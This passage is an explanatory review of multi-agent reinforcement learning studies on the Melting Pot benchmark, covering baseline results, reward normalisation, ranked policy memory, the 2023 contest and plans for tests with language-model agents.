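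This also affects a chicken scenario with five focal players and three unconditional doves. Agapiou and colleagues say that the focal players can score high by playing hawk. If all five always did so, they would score 0 whenever they met one another and average only 2.14, compared with 3 for always playing dove. Hawk raises their score only if they use it selectively, and they would average 3.86 if they played hawk against the three doves and dove against one another.

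### What the baseline agents achieved

Agapiou and colleagues compared their selfish agents with prosocial variants that learned from the group's average reward, again with three runs of a billion steps on each substrate. Selfish agents did better on average across the suite. Like Willis and colleagues, Agapiou's team says that shared rewards can lead to unclear feedback and lazy agents. Leibo and colleagues had found with the first version of the suite that training on collective reward often made agents less robust to new partners.

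The prosocial agents nevertheless did best in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt substrates, and in two versions of Harvest. In Cleanup, only prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than acting at random.

The choice of scenarios may partly explain the results in the matrix games. The table below compares two populations in the eight-player scenarios, one that always plays green and one that always plays red. The comparison assumes random meetings, pure strategies and no shortages. It also assumes that reciprocators have already turned against the red players and that mixed background groups are half green and half red.

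| Game | Scenarios in which green does better | Average for always green | Average for always red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 6 of 7 | 2.89 | 1.28 |
| Stag hunt | 7 of 8 | 3.11 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 of 6 | 2.86 | 1.76 |

Most scenarios contain either reciprocators or a majority of focal players, and in both cases a cooperative population does well without recognising its partners. Prosocial training can therefore raise the score in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt just by making agents cooperate more often, even if they don't adapt to their partners.

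By this calculation, prosocial agents should also have an advantage in chicken, but Agapiou and colleagues don't list it among the games where such agents did best, possibly because a pair in Melting Pot's version earns the most when exactly one player yields. Prosocial agents may therefore learn to split the roles with familiar partners, and this arrangement can fail with strangers.

The ranking of the team's three learning algorithms is less informative. The simplest, an actor-critic method, did best, although it had ranked last in the first version. The researchers think it improved mainly because they added a component that adjusts for the scale of rewards. They did not tune any of the methods carefully and present the results as a rough guide to what standard algorithms can do.

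### How scaling can hide failure

To compare scenarios with very different rewards, Agapiou and colleagues convert returns to a scale from 0 to 1:

(agent's return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return).

An agent that moves at random usually gets the lowest return, and the highest usually goes to an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained for a billion steps on the test scenario itself.

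In Coins, the random agent's return was a large negative number, whereas agents that always defect usually earn about zero. Suppose the random agent earns −90, the best agent 10 and a defecting agent 0. On a scale where the random agent scores 0 and the best agent scores 1, the defecting agent scores 90/100, or 0.9. The trained agents in Coins looked successful even though they did not cooperate, because most of the scale measured the difference between a random agent and a competent defector.

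The top of the scale can also be misleading. In some scenarios, including one in Cleanup where free riders join a focal majority, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. The best available return then understated what was possible, which made the other agents' scores look too high. But when a visitor meets unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, a successful exploiter learns to defect. Its return sets the top of the scale, so a cooperative agent scores below 1 no matter how well it cooperates.

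### Training with varied partners

If agents fail with strangers because they have met too few kinds of partner, more variety in training should help. Qiu and colleagues create this variety from an agent's own past. Their method, called ranked policy memory (RPM), works as follows:

1. During training, save copies of the agents' policies and sort them into ranks by the return they earned.
2. At the start of some episodes, give each player a saved policy drawn from a random rank.
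3. Use the resulting play to train the current policies, then save them too.

The agents therefore learn from games among players of very different ability, not just among agents that improve at the same pace. Drawing a rank first also ensures that the many weak policies from early training don't crowd out the few strong ones.

The team trained agents on six substrates for 200 million frames and tested them in one scenario from each. RPM improved on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, by about 402% on average. Such percentages depend heavily on the baseline score, since a rise from 1 to 5 is a 400% gain. Most of the comparison methods did poorly in the prisoner's dilemma and two coordination games.

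Ranking the saved policies made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. RPM earned 10.56 per episode, compared with 9.78 when the team drew saved policies without ranking them. In a game where players only had to choose the same colour, RPM earned 0.76 and the unranked version earned 0.22. When each rank in the prisoner's dilemma covered five points of return, RPM's result fell to 4.24, which is worse than having no ranks.

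The stag hunt test placed one focal agent among seven players who always hunt stag. RPM agents reached a return of about 14, but an agent that hunts stag regardless of partner would also do well. Testing the same agents among hare hunters would show whether they had learned to recognise their partners or only to hunt stag.

RPM's saved policies may also differ more in skill than in strategy. A beginner that collects both colours is a new kind of partner, but training with it doesn't teach an agent what happens after defecting on a grim reciprocator. Madhushani and colleagues produced different strategies more directly, by varying their partners' concern for others. Qiu and colleagues suggest sorting saved policies by behaviour as a possible extension.

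### The 2023 contest

A public contest, described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), tested a wider range of approaches and attracted more than 600 participants. They had to enter agents for four substrates: the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, Cleanup, a berry-planting game and a game about claiming territory. In the final round, the organisers ran the entries of 23 teams in 51 unseen scenarios, with 80 episodes each. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

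The winning entry used separate hand-written rules for each substrate and involved no learning. Its description matches the rules of a team called Marlshmallows in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, which also sets out how four other leading teams approached the prisoner's dilemma:

| Team | Approach to the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written rules: prefer red, and seek an encounter after collecting two resources of one colour |
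| monkey_king | Hand-written rules: seek cooperation, but switch to red after repeated defections |
| rookie | Make each agent a pure cooperator or a pure defector, and don't let defectors start encounters |
| Tess-v1 | Train with extra reward for collecting green and for cooperative encounters, and a penalty for collecting red |
| MeltingTeam | Train with a matrix that pays 3 for mutual cooperation and nothing otherwise |

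Focal agents that prefer red earn less when they meet one another. Two players who each pick up two red resources earn 1.69 each, compared with 2.69 each for two green ones. MeltingTeam reported that pure cooperation generally brought a higher average focal return than pure defection, which agrees with the calculation for the published scenarios. The team would have preferred its agents to cooperate with each other and defect against the rest, but they couldn't easily use images to tell the two groups apart.

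Trivedi and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the abilities of eight entries from their scores. The overall winner had the lowest estimated ability of the eight in the prisoner's dilemma, and the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* rates all eight as low in this ability. The winner still came first because the ranking averaged scores across all four substrates, so very high scores elsewhere made up for its poor result in the prisoner's dilemma.

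Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, and that this problem was worst among entries with hand-written rules. In one recorded territory game, two focal agents killed the only background player and then shared the territory peacefully.

Agents had to recognise their own side before they could cooperate selectively. The Marlshmallows agents began the territory game with a fixed sequence of moves and treated any neighbour that didn't perform it as an outsider. In Cleanup they lined up along a wall and divided the jobs between them. Some focal agents also took advantage of background players that would clean if one focal agent started. These focal agents cleaned just long enough to get the background players cleaning, then went to eat apples.

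These agents cooperated mainly with one another. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the ranking measured only the focal players' returns. For future contests, the organisers recommend ranking teams separately on each substrate, designing more varied scenarios and using several measures of social welfare.

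### Language-model agents

The organisers planned a successor contest for agents based on language models, using a simulation framework called Concordia instead of Melting Pot's grid worlds. This makes the two kinds of agent hard to compare, because a difference in results could come from either the agents or the environment.

The Schelling diagrams in *OpenSocialJax* come closer to a comparison, but only for Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, language models gained by defecting on cooperators, unlike the trained agents in *SocialJax*. The diagrams describe incentives, however, and don't show which kind of agent would earn more. Every player was also a copy of the same model, so none met an unfamiliar kind of partner.

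These results do not show whether language models do better or worse than trained agents in the chicken, stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma or mushroom scenarios. A direct test would replace the focal agent with a language model in the same scenarios, with the same background players, and report both sides' returns.
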